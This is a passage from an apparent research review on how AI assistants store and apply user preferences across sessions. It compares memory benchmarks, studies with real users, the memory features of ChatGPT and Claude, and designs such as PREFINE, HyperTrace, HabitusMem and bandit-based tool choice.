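If the benefit of applying a preference correctly equals the harm of applying it wrongly, the assistant should apply it whenever it is more likely than not to fit. If a missing safety warning is 99 times as bad as a needlessly long answer, the assistant should be more than 99% sure before leaving the warning out. The argument for applying preferences broadly is therefore much stronger for restaurant tips than for questions about generators, and the assistant should not use the same level of caution for both.

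Human preferences also count against using memory at every opportunity. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which 87 people compared answers to their own questions, written with and without their stored memories. When the model used memories only where they would meaningfully improve the answer, people preferred the version with memory 43.3% of the time and the one without it 40.6%. When it used memories wherever possible, they preferred the version with memory 34.6% of the time and the one without it 49.3%. The researchers had selected questions on which memory substantially changed the answer, so the differences may be smaller in everyday use.

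Even a relevant preference can become tiresome if an assistant keeps bringing it up. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests for this repetition, as well as for irrelevant and socially inappropriate uses of preferences, such as mentioning a user's interest in facial surgery in a hotel recommendation.

### Letting users set the strength of memory

A user who knows when old preferences matter could tell the assistant how heavily to rely on them. In *Controllable Memory Usage*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) score this reliance from 1 (the answer draws mainly on general knowledge) to 5 (it closely follows the user's earlier work). Answers from Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly scored 4 or 5, even when the prompt told the models to rely little on memory.

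Huang and colleagues then trained two small Qwen3 models to follow requests for more or less reliance, phrased in ordinary language. They measured error as the absolute difference between the level of the answer and the level the user wanted. Training reduced Qwen3-8B's average error from 1.57 to 1.13, while giving the untrained model a detailed description of the desired level reduced it to 1.40. An error of 1.13 is still large, since a model that always answered at level 3 would average 1.2 if the requested levels were evenly spread.

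People could notice the effect of the training. When annotators judged which of two answers relied more on memory, they agreed with the intended order 77% of the time for the trained model and 65% for the untrained model with the description. Guessing would give 50%. Hiding some of the memories before the model answered was almost as effective for Qwen3-8B, where a judge model chose the trained model's answers over this method's in 51.7% of comparisons. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the figure was 58.6%. The tests covered only simulated research and tutoring projects.

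People may also want more than one control. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users of AI companions described permission and control at several layers. Some valued being remembered without having to ask, and turning down a single setting for all memory would prevent that.

A single setting for memory strength also can't solve the generator problem. To answer safely, the assistant has to rely fully on "has an attached garage" and ignore "likes short answers", but the setting strengthens or weakens both entries together.

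## Evidence from real users

Unlike simulated users with assigned preferences, real people don't always agree with themselves. *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently people repeat their own choices. Nineteen computer science researchers used an assistant that searches scientific papers and writes a report on a question. Before writing, the assistant proposed eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets, and the researcher ticked the ones they wanted. Five months later, 18 of the researchers returned to four of their questions and chose again.

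Balepur and colleagues score agreement with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted picks that were right) and recall (the share of actual picks that the prediction included):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is the average of two F1 values, one for the actions that a researcher picked and one for those the researcher left out. If a researcher picks 22 of 32 actions on each of two occasions, and 18 of the picks are the same, F1 is 0.82 for the picked actions and 0.60 for the others, which averages 0.71. Picking 22 at random the second time would give about 0.50.

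When the researchers chose again five months later, their new choices predicted their original ones with an F1 of 0.672. GPT-5 scored 0.664 on the original choices when it had each researcher's history of other choices, so on average it did about as well as the researchers.

This inconsistency limits what a summary can predict. If someone wants definitions in one report but not the next, for reasons the request doesn't reveal, no record of the past can predict both choices. But 0.672 is not a strict ceiling. If a researcher ticks an action on a random 80% of occasions, two of their choices will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts a tick will be right 80% of the time. GPT-5's history also came from the same five weeks as the choices it had to predict, so there was less change between the two.

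Self-agreement varied widely between researchers, from 0.434 to 0.945, although each figure rests on only about 32 choices. GPT-5 predicted the least consistent researchers' choices better than they did themselves. It did worse than the most consistent researchers at predicting their choices, so a better memory could still help with them.

Some of the reversals had clear reasons. One researcher asked for definitions of fall detection because they suited the intended audience. Five months later, the same researcher rejected them because this time the researcher was reading the report and already knew what a fall was.

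A summary could record that this person wants definitions when writing for others, but the assistant would still have to find out who the next report was for. Balepur and colleagues suggest that some users may always need a way to tell the assistant what they want.

People are inconsistent over much shorter periods too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Tastes probably change little in three days, so some of the inconsistency over five months may also be ordinary variation rather than changing tastes. This is another reason not to revise a summary after one contrary choice.

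DRACULA also tested how much is lost when a summary replaces a user's history. On the main test set, GPT-5 scored 0.683 when given a researcher's past choices and 0.631 when given five rules it had inferred from them. Random guessing scored 0.497, so the rules kept nearly three-quarters of the history's advantage over guessing. With standard errors of about 0.02, the loss is likely but not certain, and a longer summary might lose less. GPT-5 did no better with five rules that the researchers wrote about themselves, scoring 0.603.

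In a follow-up, the assistant proposed new actions using different information about the researcher. The researchers picked 81.7% of the actions based on the question alone, without personal information. They picked more of those based on their past choices (85.7%), but fewer of those based on their own written rules (74.1%) or on research papers that reflected their interests (68.2%).

### A month of real activity

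*PersonaMem-v3* derives its 200 users from more than a million likes, skips and other reactions that people made on social media over 30 days. The behaviour is realistic, but no history belongs to one person because, to protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools about ten people with similar interests and draws each user's record from the pool. GPT-5.5 then wrote the profiles, chats and messages.

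The researchers found 1,554 sustained patterns of interest. In 77% of them, the user kept returning to the same subject. Another 13% faded, 8% emerged during the month and 1% were short bursts. This is encouraging for a preference summary, since most of the interests it recorded would still hold a few weeks later. But the figures probably overstate individual stability, because short-lived interests were less likely to count as sustained and pooling ten people can hide one person's loss of interest.

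A separate test used questions posed after a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, had expired. GPT-5.5 scored 79.9% with a text memory it wrote and updated itself, 73.1% with the long history and 56.9% with Mem0. It still used the outdated interest in 25.7% of its answers with the text memory, and in 51.4% with Mem0. The text memory beat the long history here, whereas notes lowered scores on HorizonBench. A likely reason is that a finished trip is easier to recognise than a change of taste that the user never states.

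The text memory worked much like profile memory. The model read the history in chunks and could add, edit, remove or merge entries, up to a limit of 4,096 tokens. Each update dropped or reworded about 14.4% of the lines, but 83.1% of the recorded facts survived to the end in some form. Halving the limit reduced survival to 63.2%, and doubling it raised survival to 90.8%. Survival does not measure accuracy, because the model should drop some facts. The larger limit improved overall scores only slightly.

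The text memory was more useful for general preferences than for details. In ordinary chat replies, GPT-5.5 scored 57.7% with the text memory and 46.6% with the full history. When a user wanted to find something they only vaguely remembered, it scored 6.2% with the text memory and 48.8% with the full history. The text memory used about 5,300 tokens per request, compared with 417,000 for the full history.

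### Three sessions with real people

Mehri and colleagues followed their simulations with a study of 19 volunteers, mostly with backgrounds in computer science or electrical engineering. Each volunteer completed four series of three sessions. Two series involved only coding, and two combined writing, mathematics and coding. In each pair of series, one used an assistant that kept notes and the other used an assistant with no memory. The volunteers rated each session from 1 to 5, and the table gives the average ratings for sessions 1, 2 and 3.

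| Tasks and memory | Followed preferences | Remembered preferences | Overall satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, notes | 3.00, 4.05, 3.89 | 1.37, 3.95, 3.63 | 3.42, 4.11, 3.89 |
| Coding, no memory | 2.95, 2.47, 2.63 | 1.16, 1.32, 1.32 | 3.79, 2.74, 2.63 |
| Mixed, notes | 2.74, 3.74, 4.47 | 1.21, 3.32, 3.95 | 3.63, 3.79, 4.26 |
| Mixed, no memory | 2.79, 2.84, 2.74 | 1.11, 2.00, 1.16 | 3.37, 3.21, 2.53 |

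By the third session, satisfaction was 1.3 points higher with notes in the coding series and 1.7 points higher in the mixed series. Both gaps are large, even for a sample of 19 people. In each series, satisfaction fell more without notes than it rose with them, which suggests that the main benefit was sparing people from repeating themselves. With notes, conversations in the mixed series also shortened from an average of 7.7 turns to 4.7.

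Mehri and colleagues describe consistent improvement over the sessions, but in the coding series every rating of the assistant with notes fell slightly between the second and third sessions. The problems changed from session to session, so the drop may be unrelated to the notes, and three sessions are too few to tell.

Some volunteers said the replies felt less personal when the task changed from one kind to another, and that restating a preference worked better than relying on the notes. The ratings only partly match these comments. Memory for preferences was rated lower in the mixed series than in the coding series at the second session, but higher at the third. The comparison is uneven because the coding series included narrow preferences, such as a style for naming variables, while the mixed series used only broad ones, such as seeing a plan before the details. Broad preferences are easier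 to apply across tasks as different as mathematics and fiction.

Mehri and colleagues assigned the volunteers most of their preferences and told them to enforce these, much as the simulator does, although the volunteers could add their own. The whole study took each person about an hour and a half. It shows that notes can help when a real person is reading the replies, but it doesn't show that the notes stay accurate for months.

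### What simulated users leave out

Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AlpsBench* that simulated users tend to reveal themselves too plainly. They used 2,500 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, and had people check the personal facts and preferences that a model had extracted from them. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 55% of the information that users expressed directly but only 0.3% of what they expressed indirectly. DeepSeek-V3.2 recovered 54% and 47%, so the difficulty of recovering indirect information depends greatly on the model.

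The best model had an F1 of 0.674 for extracting memories and 0.779 for updating them. The leading models had similar updating scores, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a sign that these models have reached a limit. But agreement between the two human annotators was only 0.763 for extraction and 0.844 for updating, so some of the models' apparent errors may reflect real disagreement about what belongs in a memory.

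Real users also role-play, which tests with simulated users who always speak as themselves would miss. If a middle-aged professional once played a student in a chatbot game, the assistant should leave that out of their CV. GPT-4.1-mini handled 26% of such cases correctly when it read the conversations, but only 14–22% when it used any of seven memory systems. An extracted fact such as "is a student" may no longer show that it came from a game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 84% correctly when it read the conversations.

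AlpsBench is also only partly natural. GPT-5.2 wrote the test questions and the new conversations that required updates, and Xiao and colleagues kept only users who had revealed something about themselves indirectly.

*BehaviorMem* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) checked memories against what people did next instead of using written test questions. It used more than three years of records from 1,194 users of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. After each batch of visits, a memory system updated its picture of the user, and a model used that picture to choose which product categories would interest the user in the next batch. Each correct category appeared with three wrong ones, so guessing would recover 25% of the correct categories. In the results in the table, Qwen3-32B wrote the memories for systems that needed a model to do so, and Qwen3.7-Plus read them.

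| Memory | Established interests | New areas |
|---|---|---|
| Recent records, not summarised | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Ranking of past categories by use and recency | 65.2% | 44.1% |
| BehaviorMem | 65.0% | 48.3% |
| LightMem | 64.6% | 47.6% |
| A-Mem | 56.5% | 46.2% |
| Persona Tree | 52.2% | 42.9% |
| Mem0 | 44.4% | 42.1% |

The raw records did best on both measures, and a simple ranking beat most of the model-written memories on established interests. Wang and colleagues' BehaviorMem combines recorded facts with traits inferred by a model. It nearly matched the raw records in new areas while using about 2,000 tokens instead of 7,300.

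The traits the model inferred about a person added little to that memory's record of what the person had done. When Qwen3-32B both wrote and read the memory, removing the recorded facts lowered recovery of established interests from 61.2% to 52.9%, while removing the inferred traits lowered it only to 60.2%. Removing the traits also lowered recovery in new areas from 44.3% to 43.2%.

Shopping is an imperfect guide to preferences. People buy gifts, stop looking for a washing machine once they have one, and probably respond to what the site recommends. The findings may also apply less well to preferences about conversation, such as wanting short answers, which leave no purchase record.

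*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the study of people's own ChatGPT memories, casts doubt on a different part of the simulations, the judge model. Its 87 participants had each used a prompt to extract a profile from their ChatGPT account, edited it and added recent events. When models had ordinary instructions to use these memories where relevant, participants preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9%. They preferred the answer with memory more often with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro they chose the answer without it 59.5% of the time.

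Automatic judges chose the answer with memory much more often than participants did. Where participants had a clear preference, they chose it in 45% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 chose it in 67%, and a reward model, which is trained to score answers as people would, chose it in 81%. GPT-5.2 matched the participants' choices about 58% of the time, barely better than the 55% it would have achieved by always choosing the answer without memory. Benchmarks that use a model to judge personalisation may therefore overstate the benefit to users.

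A small model trained on the participants' choices matched those choices 72.8% of the time. It gave the most weight to headings and length, but also favoured relevant memories and penalised unwarranted assumptions about the user.

### Memory in ChatGPT and Claude

Commercial assistants now keep memories for many real users. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two main sources of memory in ChatGPT. Saved memories are details the user has explicitly asked it to remember. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, but OpenAI warns that it does not retain every detail and recommends saved memories for anything it should always have available.

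A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" selects useful information from past chats. In 2026, OpenAI introduced a new version and a summary page where users can review and correct what ChatGPT has remembered, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. OpenAI tells users who want to remove something completely to delete it from the summary, saved memories, chats, files and connected apps, and notes that changes can take time to spread.

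In a forum thread titled *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user who had relied on saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" found the switch to a summary disruptive. This is a single complaint, but the two kinds of memory do differ. Someone who writes an instruction expects it to keep its wording, whereas an automatic summary may rephrase or drop it.

Claude's earlier memory closely resembled the loop that LifeSim tested. Syracuse University says that after each chat, Claude extracted details such as the user's role and preferred format and stored them as a running summary. Claude now adds topics to its memory during a conversation instead of summarising the chat afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

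SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) dates the change to 25 August. Users can view the memory topic by topic and edit or delete any of it. By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health or religion. Work projects have separate memories. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* describes an editable summary that Claude writes for each project at the end of the day. Separate memories could reduce the leakage between contexts described earlier if the user starts the chat in the right project.

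Editing lets real users correct mistakes in their summaries, an option simulated users rarely have. In the earlier model of correction and corruption, editing raises p, the chance that a wrong entry becomes right. The benefit depends on how often people read their summaries and whether they notice omissions, which are harder to spot than errors.

OpenAI reports that, in its internal tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between the 2025 and 2026 systems, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the same figures. They compare two versions of the product, so they do not show whether the system's memory of one person becomes more or less accurate from month to month, and no company appears to have published figures that do.

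## Designs that store evidence, scope and confidence

An entry such as "prefers trains" does not record the evidence for the preference, its scope or the writer's confidence in it. Several designs from 2026 add one of these, or use ordinary code to do the estimating. Their experiments suggest what a plain summary lacks.

### Checking a preference before storing it

*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) added a check to the loop. Its system, PREFINE, keeps one short statement of the user's preferences. After each session, a model proposes a new statement η from the old one, M<sub>t</sub>, and the latest session. Another call to the same model compares η with the record of every session so far to judge whether it is supported by the evidence, general enough to reuse, able to guide an action, and consistent over time. If η passes,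 it becomes M<sub>t+1</sub>. If not, the model revises it in response to the objections, up to five times.

In their example, a user chooses a cheap restaurant and a free attraction in earlier sessions, then rents a compact car in session 7. The model proposes "prefers compact cars", which fails the check because it rests on one session and only restates what the user rented. The revised version, "prefers budget-friendly options", also fits the earlier choices, so it goes into memory. When the user later asks for a flight without naming a class, the assistant books economy, although no earlier session involved flights.

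The benchmark has 459 histories averaging 15 sessions, and each request leaves out a setting that the assistant must fill in. On requests with no other context, the average F1 across five models was 60.6 with PREFINE, 44.3 with A-Mem and 35.3 with the full history. When the missing setting had never appeared in the history, PREFINE scored 32.3 and the full history 17.5.

Yoon and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure. The table averages three models on requests with no other context.

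| What the model had | F1 |
|---|---|
| The full history | 29.7 |
| A proposed statement, unchecked | 21.5 |
| A statement revised five times, unchecked | 13.4 |
| A checked statement, one revision allowed | 55.7 |
| A checked statement, five revisions allowed | 57.9 |
| A checked statement, ten revisions allowed | 57.1 |

The unchecked statement is close to ordinary profile memory, and it did worse than having no summary. Revising it without a check made it even worse, so extra revision doesn't explain the gain from checking. But the check is also the only step that goes back to the earlier sessions. A writer that reread them while drafting might do as well without a separate check.

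The check can also let through weakly supported claims. In another published trace, the user's only recorded action was a search for films rated 6. After rejecting two of the model's attempts, the check passed "accepts modest options rather than top-tier ones", though one film search hardly supports it. Later sessions happened to be consistent with that description.

The result for unseen settings depends heavily on which model writes the memories. GPT-OSS-20B wrote the ones behind the score of 32.3. When Gemma4-12B wrote them, the average fell to 19.8, and three of the five readers did worse than with the full history.

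### Keeping rival explanations

A single statement forces the writer to settle on one explanation early. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, instead keep five weighted hypotheses about what the user wants. Their users choose between several candidate replies. For each hypothesis h<sub>k</sub>, a model scores the replies as someone with that preference might, and a formula turns the scores into the probability of the user's actual choice. The weight then changes in proportion:

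new w<sub>k</sub> ∝ old w<sub>k</sub> × P(choice | h<sub>k</sub>)

At the end of the session, the system blends the weights w into the stored weights p:

p′ = (1 − α)p + αw, with α = (1 − e<sup>−n</sup>)√(1 − H)

Here n is the number of informative choices in the session. H measures how evenly the five weights are spread, from 0 (all the weight on one hypothesis) to 1 (equal weights). A long session that clearly favours one hypothesis therefore changes the memory more than a short, ambiguous one.

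Suppose one of five hypotheses about Nadia is that she likes short lists. Its stored weight is 0.30, and all five hypotheses start the session with a weight of 0.20. She picks a short reply over a long one. If the short-list hypothesis gives that choice a probability of 0.9 and the other four give it 0.5, its session weight rises to 0.31. The session weights are still almost even, so α is only 0.09 and the stored weight rises only from 0.300 to 0.301. After three such choices, the session weight is 0.59, α is 0.46 and the stored weight rises to 0.43. Only new choices change the session weights, which helps avoid the double counting described earlier.

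The rule may also have the unwelcome effect of weakening hypotheses that a session never involved. Shen and colleagues don't specify whether it applies to them, but if it does, their w is zero and they shrink by the factor 1 − α. Two sessions like Nadia's, with α at 0.46, would then take an unrelated preference from 0.30 to 0.09, below the 0.1 at which the system stops using stored hypotheses in its replies.

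On PRISM, a dataset of real people's choices between chatbot replies, HyperTrace predicted 61.4% of choices after each person's first 20 turns. Dynamic Cheatsheet, a running summary limited to ten points, predicted 54.4%. The summary adapted quickly to new topics, but its scores dropped sharply around the point where most people began a new conversation. With simulated users from PersonaMem-v2, HyperTrace scored 37.7% and Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 30.4%.

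Removing any major part of HyperTrace lowered its accuracy to close to or below that of the summary. Accuracy fell most, to 50.5%, without the filter that skips turns with no useful evidence, such as greetings. This filter had skipped 49% of turns. Accuracy was 54.9% without the long-term store, 54.6% without the blending rule and 55.7% without topic labels.

None of these tests reduced the five hypotheses to one, so they don't show that keeping rival hypotheses helps. The test that came closest used a version of the system that uses less compute. When hypotheses became too similar, replacing the duplicates with rewordings instead of new ideas lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 56.0%.

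Chance could explain some of these differences. The 50 users had 1,206 turns in total, so only about 200 choices came after turn 20, and each score has a standard error of at least three points. The lead over the summary is encouraging because it appears on both datasets, but the order of the smaller losses means little.

HyperTrace also needs users to choose between replies, which they seldom do in ordinary use. It can't learn directly from a complaint.

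A list of weighted preferences may not be enough, as one failure shows. A user asked the assistant not to remember an interest in African literary classics. HyperTrace recorded the restriction, but from the same turn it also inferred and kept an interest in discussing postcolonial literature.

### Recording grounds, scope and status

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives every entry four fields: a claim, the messages that support it, the situations where it applies and its status. The status can be active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted at the user's request. An order for oat milk can therefore stay in memory with the scope "this delivery only", without affecting later orders.

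HabitusMem keeps the raw history and writes a fresh set of records for each request, so its update rule is

S<sub>t</sub> = W(H<sub>t</sub>, q<sub>t</sub>)

where H<sub>t</sub> is the history and q<sub>t</sub> is the request. An error in one set of records can't pass into the next. The price is a slow extra step, averaging about 17 seconds per request on one graphics processor. The history may also not fit into the writer's context. In the tests on PersonaMem-v2, the writer saw only the first 32,000 characters.

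In one published case, a user who had preferred modernist architecture to colonial styles asked the assistant to forget this, and the new records marked the preference as retracted. The user later asked for examples of striking contemporary buildings, and the assistant had to choose among four replies. Three brought up the retracted preference in different words. The assistant compared each reply with the retracted record and chose the fourth, which didn't mention the preference.

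Marking a preference as withdrawn has several advantages over deleting it. If the old conversations remain on file, a writer that rereads them could infer the same preference again unless something records that the user withdrew it. The assistant also needs to know what to avoid so that it can recognise it when it is worded differently. And a user may withdraw a preference that is still true. Someone who no longer wants to hear about modernism may like it as much as ever, so replacing the entry with "prefers colonial styles" would be wrong.

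Little experimental evidence supports marking. Lu and colleagues did not compare it with deletion, but they constructed ten short histories in which a user retracted a preference. HabitusMem recorded all ten retractions, but one answering model followed only one of them and the other only two. The one model tested with plain-text records, which never marked the retraction, failed all ten times. Marking also leaves the information on file. In the architecture case, the record that helped the assistant named the preference the user had asked it to forget. If the user's concern is privacy, the provider should delete both the record and the conversation.

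The next table compares HabitusMem with an ordinary summary of the history, with Qwen3.5-397B as the answering model. The version without fields had the same training examples but wrote plain bullet points.

| | Summary | HabitusMem | HabitusMem without fields | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem-v2, accuracy | 48.4% | 53.7% | 52.4% | 56.9% |
| VitaBench 2.0, average success | 31.4% | 32.9% | 32.5% | 33.8% |
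| VitaBench 2.0, all four attempts succeeded | 7.0% | 13.1% | 17.3% | 13.0% |

HabitusMem was almost twice as consistent as the summary, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that summaries tend to give less consistent results than retrieval. But the fields can't explain this, because the plain bullet points were even more consistent. On PersonaMem-v2, the fields added only 1.3 points.

Giving the writer the request mattered much more. Without it, accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 fell to 40.0%, well below the summary's. The writer also needed training to use the request, since an untrained version gained only one point when given it. Lu and colleagues trained the writer on a separate part of PersonaMem-v2, so the five-point lead over the summary reflects training on similar questions as well as the design.

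The scope field may matter more when a preference applies only in particular situations. In ten constructed cases, a preference applied only when the user was with a partner, and the user then asked about a solo activity. Qwen answered all ten correctly with the fields and seven without them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, given the same records with the fields, answered only two correctly.

### Estimating preferences outside the language model

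Some preferences are easy to express as numbers, and ordinary code can then do the updating. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2026), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, track five features of a conversation, including reply length and formality, in a system called PAMU. For a feature with the value x<sub>t</sub> at turn t, the system keeps R<sub>t</sub>, the plain average of the last few turns, and an exponential average:

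E<sub>t</sub> = βE<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − β)x<sub>t</sub>

The exponential average E<sub>t</sub> keeps every old value but gives it less weight each turn. PAMU blends it with R<sub>t</sub> as λR<sub>t</sub> + (1 − λ)E<sub>t</sub> and converts the result into an instruction such as "brief" or "formal". A large gap between R<sub>t</sub> and E<sub>t</sub> may mean the user has changed.

In a published example, a user who has been enjoying short jokes suddenly needs help with a serious task. The table shows the rule applied to the formality scores reported for this example, with a two-turn window, β = 0.8 and λ = 0.5 chosen for illustration. The exponential average starts from the mean of the first two turns.

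| Turn | Formality | Recent average | Exponential average | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

By turn 5, the recent average has almost caught up, while the exponential average is only halfway there. If the serious task had been a single odd turn, the exponential average would have been the better guide. With β at 0.8, an exponential average covers half the distance to a new level in about three turns and reduces independent random variation to a third. With β at 0.95, it takes about 14 turns and reduces the variation to a sixth. A blend is a compromise because no value of β both responds quickly and protects strongly against noise. Nadia's summary writer faced the same conflict.

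The evidence for PAMU is weak. Sun and colleagues added it to existing memory systems and asked small, older models questions about long conversations. With LLaMA-7B, it raised A-Mem's F1 on questions about time from 17.6 to 23.2. But these questions test recall of facts, and an instruction about style may have raised the score just by making the answers' wording more like that of the reference answers.

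The ablations are also hard to explain. On a combined measure of answer quality for the same questions, A-Mem scored 16.1 without PAMU and 22.4 with it. Removing the recent average lowered the score to 15.4, and removing the exponential average lowered it to 14.1. Both scores are worse than the score without PAMU, even though either average alone should be a reasonable estimate of style.

Hao and colleagues also separate fast and slow changes in VARS, the retrieval system that performed about as well as session notes in their version of MultiSessionCollab. VARS represents each stored preference as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Each user has a long-term vector z<sub>L</sub>, which carries over between sessions, and a short-term vector z<sub>S</sub>, which starts each session at zero. A stored preference gets a retrieval bonus if its vector v points in a similar direction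 to the user's:

score = relevance to the request + (β<sub>L</sub>z<sub>L</sub> + β<sub>S</sub>z<sub>S</sub>) · v

The user's next message supplies a reward. Words such as "thanks" raise it, and words such as "redo" lower it. Both vectors then move by

Δ = ηg(r − b)(v<sub>shown</sub> − v<sub>average</sub>)

where η is the step size, r is the reward and b is the user's usual reward. The factor g reduces the step when retrieval was probably not responsible for the user's reaction. The last bracket compares the preferences shown to the model with the average of the candidates. Take a single dimension in which that difference is 0.5, with a reward of 1, a usual reward of 0, g = 0.6 and a step size of 0.01. Both vectors move by 0.003 towards the preferences shown. The short-term vector then fades turn by turn, and only the long-term change survives into the next session.

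Compared with session notes, VARS reduced the share of sessions that ran out of turns from 28.8% to 26.4%, and users wrote 7% less. Both differences were significant at the 5% level in one-sided tests (p = 0.046 and p = 0.021), but only the reduction in user writing would be significant in a two-sided test.

The gap was much larger between VARS and the same retrieval system without user vectors, where 44.3% of sessions ran out of turns. The long-term vectors probably did not cause this, because their average length was only 0.0033 after 60 sessions. If the preference vectors have lengths near 1, as is common, the long-term bonus would be a few thousandths before weighting, enough only to reorder near ties. In a smaller ablation, success ranged from 70.0% with no user vectors to 74.0% with both, but 150 sessions per version are too few to distinguish these scores.

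*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) goes further and uses statistics to make the choice. Its simulated users ask for something that several tools could provide, such as a cappuccino, without naming the tool they prefer. A language model identifies the type of task, then a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which option works best, picks the tool. The model overrides the pick only when the request names a tool.

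The bandit scores each tool by its estimated success plus a bonus for uncertainty. If the score ignores the wording of the request, a tool with s successes in n attempts scores

s/(n + 1) + c/√(n + 1)

where c sets how much the bandit explores. Take c = 1 and a coffee service that has suited the user eight times out of nine. It scores 0.80 + 0.32 = 1.12, while an untried service scores 1, so the bandit stays with the favourite. After two failures in a row, the favourite's score falls to 0.96 and the bandit tries the other one. An assistant that occasionally tries an alternative is also less likely to fall into the self-reinforcing errors described earlier.

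The table shows how often Qwen3-30B and the bandit picked the right tool for new requests after 500 rounds of learning.

| How the system chose | Users with one favourite per task | Users who vary |
|---|---|---|
| Model without user history | 23.9% | 24.3% |
| Model with a log of attempts and successes in its prompt | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Model with the bandit's estimates in its prompt | 34.1% | 26.4% |
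| Bandit alone | 80.4% | 39.5% |
| Bandit, with the model able to override | 84.3% | 46.2% |

For users whose choices varied, the bandit's estimates were almost useless when the model only read them in its prompt. Results were much better when the bandit made the choice, so ordinary code avoided the failures to apply stored preferences described earlier. The scores in the last column are low partly because nobody can predict every choice of a user who varies at random.

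The method suits a narrow range of preferences. In the simulator Gan and colleagues built, the system gets feedback right after every choice on whether it was correct. Real users give such clear feedback much less often. A bandit also needs a fixed list of options, so it could more easily learn which booking app Nadia uses than what tone she likes in a letter to her landlord.

### Inferring preferences when the request arrives

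*QUMem* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the final judgement about a user until there is a request to answer. As messages arrive, a small model classifies each one as continuing the current event or starting a new one. When an event ends, a larger model extracts facts, preferences and more general insights from it, each with its position in time and a link to its source. In the paper's example, the fact is that the user joined a swimming club, the preference is for swimming classes with a supportive environment, and the insight is that the user tends to choose low-pressure places to exercise.

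The update only adds entries, M<sub>k+1</sub> = M<sub>k</sub> ∪ g(E<sub>k</sub>), where g(E<sub>k</sub>) is the set extracted from event k. When a request arrives, the model works out what information about the user it needs, searches the three types of entry, and infers which preferences hold now and apply to the request. If the swimmer asked about yoga classes, it could search for the insight about low-pressure exercise as well as any mention of yoga.

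On PersonaMem, an earlier benchmark with changing preferences, GPT-4o-mini reached 61.02% accuracy with QUMem, compared with 52.99% with Mem0, the best of the other systems tested. QUMem raised Gemini-3.5-flash's accuracy from 63.29% to 70.58%. With GPT-4o-mini, QUMem's lead over Mem0 was 6.3 points for histories of 32,000 tokens and 8.4 points for histories of a million tokens. QUMem also did better on questions about how a preference had developed, scoring 61.1% against 50.6%.

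Wang and colleagues compared QUMem with Mem0, A-Mem and Zep, which all store separate entries, so we can't tell from these figures how it would compare with a preference summary. The gain also requires three extra model steps for every request, whereas a summary is ready to use.

### Ingredients the designs share

The next table compares the designs on three ingredients that recur, and shows who built the tests behind the main results.

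| Design | Goes back to the original record | Limits the effect of weak evidence | Records where a preference applies | Tests built by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREFINE | To check each proposal | Rejects unsupported statements | No | Same team |
| HyperTrace | No | Skips uninformative turns | By topic | Other teams |
| HabitusMem | For each request | Cites the evidence | In its own field | Other teams |
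| PAMU | No | Averages over turns | No | Another team |
| VARS | No | Discounts doubtful rewards | By condition | Overlapping team |
| Bandit | No | Averages over attempts | By type of task | Same team |
| QUMem | Through source links | Weighs entries for each request | Inferred for each request | Other teams |

PREFINE and the bandit showed the largest gains, but on benchmarks that their own teams built and that suit their methods. In PREFINE's benchmark, the choices supporting a preference always outnumber those against it. On tests from other teams, HyperTrace beat a summary by about seven points, and HabitusMem beat one by about five. These smaller gains are a better guide to what another team might expect.

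Going back to the original record has the most support. PREFINE, HabitusMem and QUMem all keep it available, and raw records beat written lessons in the puzzle experiments and most written memories in the Taobao data. Filtering evidence has the next most support, since removing PREFINE's check or HyperTrace's filter hurt results more than removing any other part tested. Scope labels helped less on average, and none of the experiments isolates the effect of storing confidence.

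A preference summary could use the two best-supported features without becoming much longer. The provider would keep the transcripts, and the writer would have to check each changed entry against them before saving it. PREFINE comes close to this, but its users' preferences never change. When preferences do change, the check could block correct updates. If Nadia had taken the train ten times before she came to prefer flying, most of the recorded trips would still be by train after her first few flights. A check that gave every session equal weight would then reject the correct update.
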